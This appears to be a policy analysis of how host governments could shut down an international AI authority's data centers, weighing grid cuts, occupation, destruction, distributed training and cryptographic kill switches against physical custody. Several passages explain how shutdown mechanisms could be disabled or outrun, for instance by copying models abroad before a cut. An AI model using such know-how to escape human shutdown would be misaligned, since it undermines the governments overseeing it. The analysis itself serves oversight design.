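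Off-switches are supposed to make up for this, but they have to keep working after the host turns hostile. Davidson warns that a government planning to break its word could secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms on the chips and then fly in soldiers to defend the site. For Plan A, he proposes banning the owner's forces from the area around its data centers and from anywhere near the host country. The United States could keep its army away from a site in Mongolia, but nobody could keep that army out of Texas, so the ban would not work for the American half of Forethought's project. If the switches failed at a concentrated site, the other members could respond only with military strikes, which would presumably kill fewer people if the site were remote.

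A ban on new data centers would also leave compute concentrated. Davidson would start with such a ban and let AI improve slowly through better software, so that there would be fewer machines to misuse if the agreement broke down. But this would preserve the initial distribution of compute, which he puts at 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else, so most countries would have little to shut down. Kokotajlo considers Davidson's plan a reasonable alternative but prefers to allow new chips, because governments can destroy a chip but cannot "uninvent" an algorithm. A physical veto likewise cannot erase what researchers learned while the machines were running, and anyone with other machines could still use that knowledge.

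### Where governments stand

None of these plans is official. The institution that 22 leaders and ministers suggested in September 2026 could do its work without owning a data center. Governments would have to decide where to build data centers only if they went further and gave an international body its own.

| Proposal | Where the compute would stand | Who could stop it | Whom it should restrain |
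|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Half in the United States, half in one or more other founding countries | Leaders of the founding countries, through kill switches; four of nine founders could also block decryption of the weights | The United States |
| Finnveden's variant | Not specified; each founder owns a fraction of the chips | Each founder, for its own chips only | Any founder that breaks the agreement |
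| *AI 2040: Plan A* | New data centers in third countries, within the rival's reach | The rival, by seizing the site or withholding a code; in practice also the host | The United States and China, each by the other |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | A few remote sites | About 30 percent of members together; military strikes at the extreme | Whoever controls the AI |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Declared, monitored facilities | Governments enforcing the treaty | Anyone trying to build superintelligence |

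## How could a host state switch off a data center, and how quickly would it work?

A host government has six main ways to stop a data center, from a written order to explosives. The table lists them roughly from least to most forceful. The estimates of how long each would take to work assume a site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) from the grid and has diesel generators with fuel for two days.

| Measure | Who has to carry it out | How soon it works | What it stops | Can the host undo it? |
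|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | The site's operator | Minutes to hours, if the operator obeys | Whatever the order names | Yes, at once |
| Cutting the grid supply | The grid company | About two days, when the diesel runs out | All large-scale computing | Yes; restarting takes hours or days |
| Cutting network links | Telecom companies | Minutes to hours | Outside users, remote control, training shared with other sites | Yes, quickly |
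| Barring staff and fuel | Police at the gates | Weeks for staff; two days for fuel if the grid is off too | Repairs, then the generators | Yes |
| Occupying the site | Police or soldiers | Hours | Everything on the site | Partly; the authority may no longer trust the machines |
| Destroying equipment | Soldiers or engineers | Minutes to hours | Everything they destroy | No; replacement takes months or years |

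### Ordering the operator to stop

A legal order to shut down works only if the people running the site obey it. The treaty would probably bar local officials from entering the authority's premises without consent, as the UN's agreement with the United States does for its New York headquarters. The authority's staff might ignore an order from the host. But the grid company, telecom companies and fuel suppliers would still be subject to the host's law, and several of the stronger measures are orders to them.

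An operator that complies can save its work and stop a training run within minutes. The host can partly check this from outside, because idle chips draw much less electricity. But a sharp fall at the grid meter could also mean the site has switched to its own generators.

An order also gives the authority notice, which it could use to send a model abroad. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, and the authority could send it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes. A host that wanted to keep the model in the country would have to cut the network before announcing anything.

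### Cutting the power

To cut the grid supply, a host state needs the grid company's control room or a crew at the substation. Opening the circuit breakers takes seconds, but a large site may have several feeds, and the company has to disconnect every one.

Operators design most data centers to ride through a loss of grid power. Batteries take over instantly, so the servers keep running. The batteries usually last only a few minutes, because they just have to carry the load while the diesel generators start, which takes somewhere between ten seconds and a minute. Five minutes at 100 MW uses about 8 megawatt-hours (MWh). Two days uses far more:

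100 MW × 48 hours = 4,800 MWh

That is nearly 600 times as much, so operators rely on diesel for long outages. A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) it produces. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh of heat, so at this rate the generator turns about 37 percent of the heat into electricity, which is normal for a big engine. The fuel for two days is then

4,800,000 kWh × 0.27 litres per kWh ≈ 1.3 million litres

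or about 37 loads for a road tanker that holds 35,000 litres. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Many operators store enough for a day or two and have contracts for further deliveries. If a host cuts the grid supply but lets 18 or 19 tankers a day through the gate, the site can keep running at full load.

The authority could also make its fuel last longer by switching off most of the chips. At 1 MW instead of 100, the same 1.3 million litres would last 200 days. One megawatt can power and cool about 75 servers with eight H100 chips each, which is enough to run dozens of copies of a large model. So cutting grid power could end a big training run within two days but still leave a small group of trained models running for months. A host worried about what those models are doing would have to do more than cut the power.

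At some AI sites, the chips would stop immediately if the grid company disconnected the site, because they have no backup power. A training run can resume after an interruption, so its operator may decide that backup power isn't worth the cost. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had left out generators and backup batteries for the AI chips at its new Atlanta site because the local grid was reliable enough.

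### Sites with their own power plants

Most data centers still get their main power supply from the grid. But on-site power plants became fairly common in plans for the largest American AI sites in 2025 and 2026, mainly because a big grid connection can take years to get. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started its Memphis data center in 2024 partly on gas turbines brought in on trailers. The developers of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned a gas plant of about 360 MW.

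If a data center has its own gas turbines, the host can still cut off their fuel by having the pipeline company close a valve. Data centers rarely store gas, so the turbines will soon stop unless they can also burn stored diesel. The host then has to give orders to two companies, the grid operator and the pipeline company, instead of one.

A 400 MWh battery would run the 100 MW site for four hours after the host cut its power, which is plenty of time to save everything and send it abroad but not to finish a training run. An on-site nuclear reactor could keep the site running much longer. Conventional reactors refuel only every 18 to 24 months, so a host could do little by withholding fuel and would have to send people into the plant to shut it down. Technology companies have signed contracts for small reactors to supply data centers, but most of these reactors are not due before about 2030.

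Members who wanted hosts to have a quick veto could use the treaty to limit the fuel and generating capacity at each site. The authority could reasonably object, because the sites need both during storms and ordinary grid failures.

### Cutting cables and closing the gates

Cutting the network links would do little to a training run on a single site, but it would interrupt one spread across several sites. It would also cut off outside users and any staff who manage the machines from another country. If the chips need a regular code from abroad to keep running, as in one version of Plan A, they would eventually stop.

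Telecom companies can disable a connection in minutes, but a large site usually has several fiber routes and might have a satellite terminal. A satellite link carries far less data than fiber but could be enough to send commands. If the danger is that a model will copy itself to machines elsewhere, the host should cut the network first, because the site's backup power would keep the model running for a while after a grid cut.

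Keeping staff out works slowly, because the people already inside can stay and software can route work around failed chips. But in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, some part breaks every few hours, so the site would gradually lose capacity without technicians and spare parts. Blocking fuel deliveries for the backup generators has no immediate effect while the grid supply is on. Once the grid supply is off, the site can run only until its stored fuel runs out.

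### The power cut at Incirlik

In July 2016, Turkey cut the outside power to Incirlik Air Base, in the south of the country, which American aircraft were using to strike the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. The Turkish state owns and operates the base, according to Stars and Stripes' *Incirlik relying on generators to power operations* (2016). Inside Defense reported that 2,700 US personnel were there and that the base was "widely believed to house tactical nuclear weapons".

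On the night of Friday, July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. A Turkish plane took off from Incirlik air base to refuel the F-16s that would bomb the parliament (Sisk 2016, *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey*). By Saturday the government was regaining control. It closed the airspace around the base, and the US consulate in nearby Adana warned that "local authorities" were stopping all movement on and off the base, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey authorities impose lockdown at İncirlik air base*.

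Accounts differ on when the power went off. Stars and Stripes reports Turkey cut it at about 7:30 on Saturday morning. Sisk writes that the power failed during the night of the coup, while American planes were still over Syria and Iraq.

Press reports attributed the cut to Turkish authorities or the Turkish government, but did not name the official who ordered it. Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base* described it as clearly part of Erdogan's effort to regain control. The nearest thing to an official explanation came from Dogan Eskinat, a spokesman for the Turkish presidency, in Fortune's *U.S. Resumes Anti-ISIS Airstrikes From Turkish Base* (2016). His quoted remarks did not mention electricity, but he called the measures at the base temporary and said the government first wanted to be sure that nobody would use the base for more attacks on civilians or government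 buildings.

The power stayed off for days after police had arrested the base's Turkish commander, which is hard to explain if the government was only trying to stop the plotters. At the time, Erdogan was demanding that the United States hand over Fethullah Gulen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania whom he blamed for the coup attempt. The Pentagon said it could not explain the outage and referred reporters to the Turks. A host can evidently keep the power off without giving a reason, leaving those affected to guess what it wants.

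The base ran on generators from July 16 to July 22, about six days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base*. (A feature on the base's website, Rumbaugh's *Lights Out* (2016), counts eight days.) The generators soon restored power to the control tower and also ran the runway lights and command systems, according to Defense Daily's *Power To Turkish Air Base Cut, U.S. Air Operations On Backup Generators*. The base didn't have enough reserve fuel to power all its facilities. Some airmen slept on cots at their workplaces, the only buildings with air conditioning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Ran Low on Reserves During Power Outage*. More fuel arrived during the outage, and a photograph in Sanders' *Incirlik Continues Operations* (2016) shows some of it waiting to be unloaded on July 22.

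The closed airspace disrupted American missions more than the power cut did. It grounded them for about a day, and they resumed on Sunday while the power was still off. A US spokesman told Military Times that flights from Incirlik against the Islamic State fell only slightly between July 16 and 19, and that aircraft from other bases made up the difference (*Incirlik has power again but Turkey mission faces uncertain future*, 2016). Another spokesman called the effect on the ground "exceedingly minimal" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*. Both spokesmen had reason to play down the disruption, but the missions clearly continued.

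A data center would cope less well than the base, which could do without power in many of its buildings and still launch aircraft. A data center's chips and cooling use nearly all of its electricity, so a site that powered only its essential equipment would do a small fraction of its normal work.

Turkey also did not take over the American part of the base. Turkish police drove in to arrest people but never searched US facilities or questioned US personnel, according to Sisk. When the Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum, they reportedly told him that Incirlik was Turkish soil and they could do nothing for him. None of these accounts mentions a Turkish move toward the nuclear weapons. Turkey put pressure on its ally without a fight, and a government hosting an AI authority might likewise prefer to act without entering the data center.

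### Sending in soldiers

Police or soldiers inside a data center can stop it much faster than a grid cut can, because they can also shut down the generators. Firefighters did this in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, after Iranian drones hit an Amazon cloud data center. They switched off both the outside supply and the generators while they fought the fire, and Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

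The firefighters were there for safety reasons, and AWS had no motive to resist them. An authority might resist a host state by locking its doors, but its guards could hardly hold off an army. Soldiers would need hours to reach the site and get in, then minutes to shut down the machines once they found the switches.

A host that occupies the site can easily leave again, but the authority would then have to check the machines for tampering and might decide it was safer to replace some of them. Unlike cutting the power from outside, occupying the site also gives the host custody of the chips and drives, whether or not it can run the authority's model on them.

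### What the strikes in the Gulf did

Iran's strikes on AWS data centers in the Gulf are the best recent evidence of what happens when someone wrecks a data center. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Iran, retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, hit two facilities in the UAE directly and damaged a third in Bahrain with a drone that landed nearby. The sites had guards, fences and cameras against intruders but no defense against missiles. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted the power supply, and the water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment.

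AWS at first expected to restore connections at the burning site within several hours. The next day it said this would take "at least a day". More than six months later, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five in each country, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

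AWS groups its data centers into regions of at least three zones. The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another, so that if one fails, the others can take over. In Bahrain, a second zone went down in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes AWS as saying that most customers had been able to resume work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

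These outages probably lasted longer than they would have in peacetime, because AWS was making repairs in a region still under attack. But a host could destroy equipment more thoroughly than a few drones could. The Wall Street Journal report puts the cost of an AI data center at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, including chips and buildings. At that price, wrecking a 100 MW site would destroy about $5 billion of property, and the authority would have to find new chips before it could replace the site.

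The UAE has responded by considering whether to build data centers underground. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that it is also considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country. Spreading the campus would make the chips harder to destroy from the air, but it would not weaken the UAE's own control over them, because the same government would control the grid at every site.

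Other countries can also press a host to shut off a data center. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments in the region not to give land or energy to AI companies that aided attacks on Iran, and threatened any that did. If a host cut off an AI authority after such a threat, the country that made the threat would in effect be exercising the veto.

### What survives a shutdown

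When a data center loses power without warning, a training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers the software needs to continue. Developers save checkpoints often because hardware failures are common in large clusters. If the last checkpoint was 40 minutes old, a run that takes several months would lose 40 minutes of work. If the backup generators work, the run doesn't have to lose anything, because the staff have time to save a new checkpoint before they stop the chips.

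The main harm to the authority is therefore the time its machines stand idle. After the host restores power, staff must restore the cooling, network and storage before they restart the chips, and some parts will fail when they come back on. The restart might take hours or days if nothing has been damaged.

Checkpoints stay on the drives when the power is off. If the only copies are at the closed site, the authority can't resume the run until the host lets it back in, much as AWS customers without backups couldn't continue elsewhere. But the authority can copy checkpoints abroad quickly. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up 14 terabytes, because it includes several extra numbers for each weight, and the 100-gigabit link could send it in about 20 minutes. An authority that expected trouble would make such copies routinely and could resume the run wherever it had enough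 free chips.

A finished model is harder still to stop from one country, because copies at other sites can go on answering users as before.

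## How much of the authority's work could one host, or several, stop?

Work can move to another country only if the machines there have room for it. Whether a host state can stop a task therefore depends on its share of the authority's compute and on how much compute the task needs. Hosts can block a task when the capacity left after they shut down is below what the task requires. If the hosts that shut down have a combined share of *s* percent, and the task needs *r* percent, they block it when

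100 − s < r

In Forethought's proposal, the United States would host half of the compute. If the eight other founders split the rest equally, each would host 6.25 percent.

Suppose a large training run needs 80 percent of the authority's compute. The United States can block it alone, because shutting down the American sites leaves only 50 percent. If three other founders shut down their sites, 81.25 percent remains and the run continues. Any four of the other founders can block the run, because shutting down their sites leaves 75 percent.

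Suppose the authority also has AI systems that enforce its rules, for instance by finding and disabling forbidden training runs, and that these systems need 10 percent of its compute. If the United States and six other hosts shut down their data centers, 12.5 percent of the compute is left and the enforcement systems keep running. They stop only if one more host joins, which leaves 6.25 percent. Without the United States, the eight other hosts can remove at most half of the compute, so they cannot stop anything that fits on the other half.

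| Share of compute the task needs | Can the United States block it alone? | How many of the other eight could block it without the United States? | How many must join the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | Any one | None |
| 80% | Yes | Any four | None |
| 60% | Yes | Any seven | None |
| 50% | No | Not even all eight | One |
| 25% | No | Not even all eight | Five |
| 10% | No | Not even all eight | Seven |
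| 1% | No | Not even all eight | All eight |

Members who fear the authority can most easily stop its largest tasks, but a system that coerces governments might be fairly small. The authority would also decide what to run on the remaining machines. If four hosts shut their sites to stop the enforcement systems, the authority could suspend the training run and give those systems the computing capacity they needed. To stop them, hosts would first have to shut down nearly everything else, including services that their own citizens use.

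If the nine founders hosted equal shares of the authority's computing capacity, each would have 11.1 percent, and any two could block the training run. But the enforcement systems could run at a single site, so stopping them would take all nine founders.

### Stopping a run or slowing it down

The 80 percent figure treats the need for compute as fixed, but a training run needs a total number of operations and can often use fewer chips for longer. A run that takes 100 days on 80 percent of the machines would take at least

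100 × 80 / 75 ≈ 107 days

on 75 percent, and at least 160 days on 50 percent. So four of the smaller hosts might delay it by only a week, and the United States by two months. There is a minimum, because the chips must have enough memory between them to hold the model during training, but for an authority with hundreds of thousands of chips it would probably be far below half.

Hosts can block a task only if it needs a certain amount of compute at a certain time. Examples include answering a cyberattack, serving millions of users at once, and a training run that the authority has to finish before a rival does. In other cases, hosts mostly just delay the task, though a two-month delay could still be enough time to call a council meeting or find out what the model is for.

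### Making every site indispensable

The arithmetic so far assumes that any site can take over another's work. Companies have good reason to build data centers this way. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network connecting the company's newest AI sites, which lets Microsoft assign different kinds of work to whichever site has free chips.

An authority could instead give each site a part of the work that no other site can do. A large model processes its input in a sequence of layers, so each of nine countries could hold a ninth of the layers. Any one country could then stop all the work by cutting the power to its site. Even if New Zealand had very few chips, it could do this as easily as the United States could.

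The whole system would also fail whenever any one site failed. Suppose each site works 99 percent of the time and the failures are independent. All nine work at once for

0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91

or about 91 percent of the time. Each site is down for less than four days a year, but the system is down for about 32.

The same thing happens with political mistakes. If each host has a 2 percent chance per year of stopping its site wrongly, perhaps in a trade dispute or after a coup, the chance that at least one does so is

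1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

or about one year in six. Over ten years it is 84 percent. With interchangeable sites, a wrongful stop would block the 80 percent training run only if the United States made the mistake, a 2 percent chance, or if at least four of the others made it at once, which is vanishingly unlikely.

Governments don't act independently. Allies might shut their sites together in the same crisis, so stoppages would happen in fewer years but affect more sites at once. The chance that at least one host wrongly stops its site in a given year is between 2 and 18 percent no matter how the hosts influence one another, so the 17 percent figure, which assumes independence, is close to the highest possible.

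Splitting a model across nine countries would also make it slow. Language models normally write one word or piece of a word at a time, and the computation for each piece would have to pass through every site. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fiber, so a 40,000 km loop through all nine would add 0.2 seconds per piece. An answer of 1,000 pieces would take more than three minutes, though the system could write many answers at once.

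The authority could also undo the arrangement. If its staff keep a complete copy of the model somewhere, they can give the missing layers to the eight remaining sites and restart. Dividing up the layers would not be enough on its own, because a site stays indispensable only while it has something that nobody can copy or quickly replace, such as a secret or a rare kind of machine.

### Training one model in several countries

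The kind of site an authority would build depends largely on how training works across long distances. In the usual method, called data parallelism, each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes a different slice of the data. The groups then average the changes they have calculated for the weights, and all apply the result before starting the next step. Mark Russinovich, a Microsoft executive, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part therefore holds up the entire job.

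Under this method, a host that shuts its site stops the run at every site, whatever its share. The run resumes once the software drops the missing site or engineers restart from a checkpoint without it.

Companies already train models across several buildings, and the distances are growing. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, drawing on Meta's own experience, that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. They expect future models to need millions of chips in regions that may be more than 200 km apart, because no single place can supply enough electricity. Microsoft has linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites for the same reason. The two are roughly 700 miles apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*.

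A much larger network also looks feasible. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, works through a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each training step would take about five seconds, and the sites would then have a quarter of a second to exchange their results. These exchanges would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

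Doing the same across oceans would be much harder. The links in Epoch AI's design carry 6 petabits a second, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. On a 40,000 km loop, the signal's travel time alone would take 0.2 of the 0.25 seconds available. The nine founding members in Forethought's proposal are spread over North America, Europe, East Asia and Oceania, so their data centers could hardly exchange results after every step of a run this large.

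Data centers that train a model together might not have to exchange data at every step. In a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their results. Synchronizing every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the data they send to roughly a twenty-fourth. Google has developed a version in which the sites also don't have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. In tests, training continued after entire groups of chips dropped out, and those groups rejoined when they came back.

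The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), describes a simulation of 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every half minute. With the chips in eight separate groups, the system spent 88 percent of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional software that can drop failed chips. The finished models, at sizes up to 9 billion weights, did about equally well on tests of text and images.

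The method treats chips that break and come back the same way as a site that a government shuts for good, though the shutdown is a more serious problem. In both cases, the remaining groups continue, and the software leaves out the missing one when it combines the results. An authority that adopted the method to cope with broken hardware would also get a training run that could survive the loss of a host.

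The software also has a setting for how many groups must report before it updates the model. Google's team usually set it to one, so training could continue with a single group. As a compromise between making sites interchangeable and making each one indispensable, an authority could require seven of its nine sites. Any three hosts could then stop the run, however many chips they had. However, the authority's engineers could presumably change the number back to one at any time, so the hosts' veto would again depend on the authority's consent.

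Hosting the central synchronizer might give one country more leverage than hosting chips does. The groups send their results to this synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. If all of it were in the Netherlands, the Dutch government could interrupt the coordination of the entire run by switching off a modest number of servers. But those servers would be easy to replace, and Google's design already divides the synchronizer into one part for each group. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further and lets sites stay in approximate agreement without a single global exchange, which makes training more robust when links fail.

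Nobody has published a test of such methods on a model as large as the best current ones. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) concludes that combining results less often saves communication but makes the sites' results combine less well. *DiLoCoX* (2025), however, presents a version for models with more than 100 billion weights and reports a negligible loss. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that the methods work better as models grow and, in some settings, beat conventional training.

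Li and colleagues found that splitting a model by layers can be the better way to train it across buildings when it has many "experts", parts that work on only some of the inputs. So an authority could train on sites that each hold an essential piece of the model. But companies are working on surviving the loss of a site, and an authority that wanted reliability would probably do the same. Members who wanted indispensable sites would have to insist on them against the engineers' advice.

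If hosts shut most of the sites, the authority could hardly replace the lost computing power with small computers connected over the internet. Epoch AI finds that projects training models this way are growing about twentyfold a year, but thinks they are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading developers this decade.

### How better algorithms wear the veto down

A task that needs 80 percent of the authority's compute this year will probably need less next year, as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If the United States and four others shut their sites, a quarter of the machines are left. That quarter can do what all of them used to do once algorithms have become four times as efficient, which takes

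log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26 years

or about 15 months.

Hosts would lose some of their power much sooner. After about five months, a 1.6-fold improvement in efficiency would cut the training run's needs from 80 percent of the compute to 50 percent. The United States could then no longer block the run alone, and the other eight hosts could not block it even together. If the enforcement systems improved at the same rate, they would need 6.25 percent of the compute instead of 10 percent. Any one site could then run them, so stopping them would take all nine hosts.

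The threefold rate is close to a common estimate. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, uses a rate at which the computing needed for the same result halves about every eight months, which would let a quarter of the machines match the former whole after 16 months. The measurements behind such figures are rough. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) also gives a halving time of about eight months, but with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the quarter could take from 10 to 28 months to catch up. The paper's data ended in 2023, and progress since then may have been faster or slower.

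Running a finished model also takes less and less computing power. According to Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. Each copy of a model that small needs far fewer chips, though matching Grok 4 on several benchmarks doesn't make it as capable overall.

These gains weaken the veto over abilities the authority already has. They weaken the veto over the next, larger model much less, because developers have mostly used better algorithms to build more capable models, not to save chips. Egan notes that each advance of the frontier still takes exponentially more compute. So hosts could keep some power to stop the authority from developing new abilities while losing the power to stop it from using existing ones. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to disable another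 country's defenses, the authority will need a smaller share of its machines for that ability every year.

New chips could weaken a host's veto faster. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An authority that expanded only in countries that left its sites alone could eventually do without a host that interfered, even if algorithms didn't improve. Forethought's draft treaty allows the project to adjust its limit on outside training runs as algorithms improve, but it has no similar rule for reducing the project's own compute. Hosts would need such a rule to keep their veto. Few authorities would accept it, because they would have to give up two thirds of their chips every year.

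### Where the machines are now

The example's even split among eight founders is far from the present distribution. Epoch AI found that as of May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union's share at 5 percent. For October 2025, it gives the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the United States, 231,000 for China, and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 together.

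These counts leave out most of the world's chips. They add up to about 1.4 million, whereas Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. *US vs China*, a website that uses Epoch AI's cluster data, puts the coverage at roughly 10 to 20 percent. The shares are therefore uncertain, and Davidson's starting figures for Plan A put China's at 8 percent rather than 15. China's share could shrink further, since Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

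If an authority simply took over the existing machines, the arithmetic would be lopsided. On the October 2025 figures, the United States has about 93 percent of the G7's compute:

1,079,000 / (1,079,000 + 79,000) ≈ 0.93

The United States' share among Forethought's nine founders would probably be similar, because Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan are in both groups and the other founders would add little. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that South Korea and Australia have no publicly known major AI data centers in operation. With 93 percent, the United States alone could stop even the enforcement systems, because only 7 percent would be left. The other eight together could not block the training run.

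To reach the fifty-fifty split, the authority would have to build a great deal outside the United States or use only a small part of the American machines. In a 10-gigawatt network, each of the eight other hosts would have 625 megawatts, about the size of Microsoft's Atlanta site, which Epoch AI estimates at 636 megawatts and $24 billion. In New Zealand, a site that size would add more than a tenth to the country's average electricity use.

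A country's physical veto covers the data centers on its territory, whoever owns them. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but some of it is in other countries. An American company's data center in Finland counts toward Finland's share, because the Finnish government can cut its power.

### Why builders go where power comes fastest

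Companies choose sites mostly by how soon they can get them running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center over twelve years in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost the owner about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's total value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost about $440 million. A site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and a developer that gets its chips earlier can train its next model earlier. Labor and land matter much less, since most of the money goes to computing equipment that costs about the same everywhere.

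The United Arab Emirates is the quickest of the ten countries, at about 22 months from approval to running chips, not counting any delay from the war with Iran. The United States takes about 24 months, and Germany is the slowest. The model rests on many assumptions, as its makers acknowledge, but an authority would probably face the same pressure to build quickly. If it valued time as companies do, a year's delay to 5 gigawatts of data centers abroad would cost it about $27 billion. Each time it needed more compute quickly, it would have a reason to build the next site in Texas and restore the balance among countries later.

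The United Arab Emirates would be another tempting host. The 5-gigawatt campus planned there could hold the entire non-American half of a 10-gigawatt network. The draft treaty would rule this out because the UAE is not one of the founding members in Forethought's proposal. Under looser rules, two hosts could each end up with half of the authority's machines, leaving every other member with none.

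Power shortages push companies to spread out, but mostly within one country. In the United States, requests for grid connections of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's study of decentralized training, and utilities often prefer several smaller customers to one very large one. Epoch still expects companies to build single campuses wherever they can and to link distant sites mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts. A network of 23 sites between Illinois and Georgia would solve the power problem, but all of the sites would be under one national government.

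### Members that host nothing

Most members of a large authority would have no data center. Under Forethought's draft, these would include every country that joined after the founders, because all the compute would be on the founders' territory. Later members could together buy up to 23 percent of the equity and would get votes in proportion to their shares, but they could not shut down any of the chips.

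Abecassis and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the present market. A country without advanced AI of its own can either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers may restrict or withdraw them, or use less AI and fall behind. They propose that middle-sized countries pool their money, researchers and compute. The assets they count on include five planned European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that construction had not begun on any of them by June 2026.

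Pooling would give more countries a say in how the machines work, but if Portugal helped pay for a gigafactory in Germany, German police would still control access to it. Portugal could ask for a smaller site of its own, which might be enough to stop the work in some cases. The training run needs 80 percent of the computing power. Once three founders with 6.25 percent each have shut their sites, 81.25 percent remains, so a fourth host with 2 percent could stop the run.

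A member without a site would have to persuade others to act. In the nine-founder example, Brazil could block the training run only by persuading either the United States or four of the other founders to switch off machines that they had paid for and were using themselves.

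## Is physical control harder to take away than a cryptographic key?

A member that hosts no data center, like Brazil, could still hold a share of a cryptographic key. The authority could give every member a veto this way, but the veto would offer little protection if the authority's engineers could quietly remove it. They would find it harder to remove a host state's physical control of a data center by technical means, though the authority has other ways to end that control.

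### The case for custody

A host country with physical custody of a data center can shut it down without software. It needs a crew to open the circuit breakers, which can be done by hand even if someone has hacked the grid company's computers. A cryptographic lock on a chip works only if its designers made no serious mistake, and a government that relies on the lock might not discover a mistake until it first tries to block the chips from running.

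The authority's engineers also can't end a host country's physical control of a data center with a technical change. They could replace a key, change how many shares it needs, or send the chips new software, perhaps without telling the members, but the host's police would still patrol the road outside. To get a site out of a host's reach, the authority has to move the machines or defend them, and the host would probably notice either.

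Any government can also see where the data centers are and work out how much of the authority's compute each host could shut down. If a key is split into shares, the other members can't tell whether a holder has lost its share or given an ally a copy. They could check that the shares still work by testing them together, while a host can test its veto alone by disconnecting a site for an afternoon.

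### The case for keys

Cryptographic keys can be used to control machines in another country. In Forethought's proposal, the eight smaller founders have no custody of the American half of the compute. If those chips also needed a code that six of the nine founders had to approve, any four founders could stop them by refusing approval, without physical access to the chips.

A key can also be more selective than physical control. A host that cuts a site's power to stop a training run also stops a hospital's AI running there. If each training run needs its own cryptographic permission, members can refuse one run without stopping anything else.

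A government that holds a cryptographic key can refuse permission by doing nothing, so it needs no troops. A treaty could make that refusal lawful, whereas a host that cut the power would probably be breaking its agreement with the authority. Governments would therefore hesitate less to refuse permission than to cut the power, which helps in a real emergency but also makes frivolous refusals more likely.

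### Locks that several governments control

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how such permissions might work. A security processor attached to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, would check the chip's work against a set of rules and could stop the chip from running. Some of the parts exist, but nobody has yet built a version that rival governments could trust.

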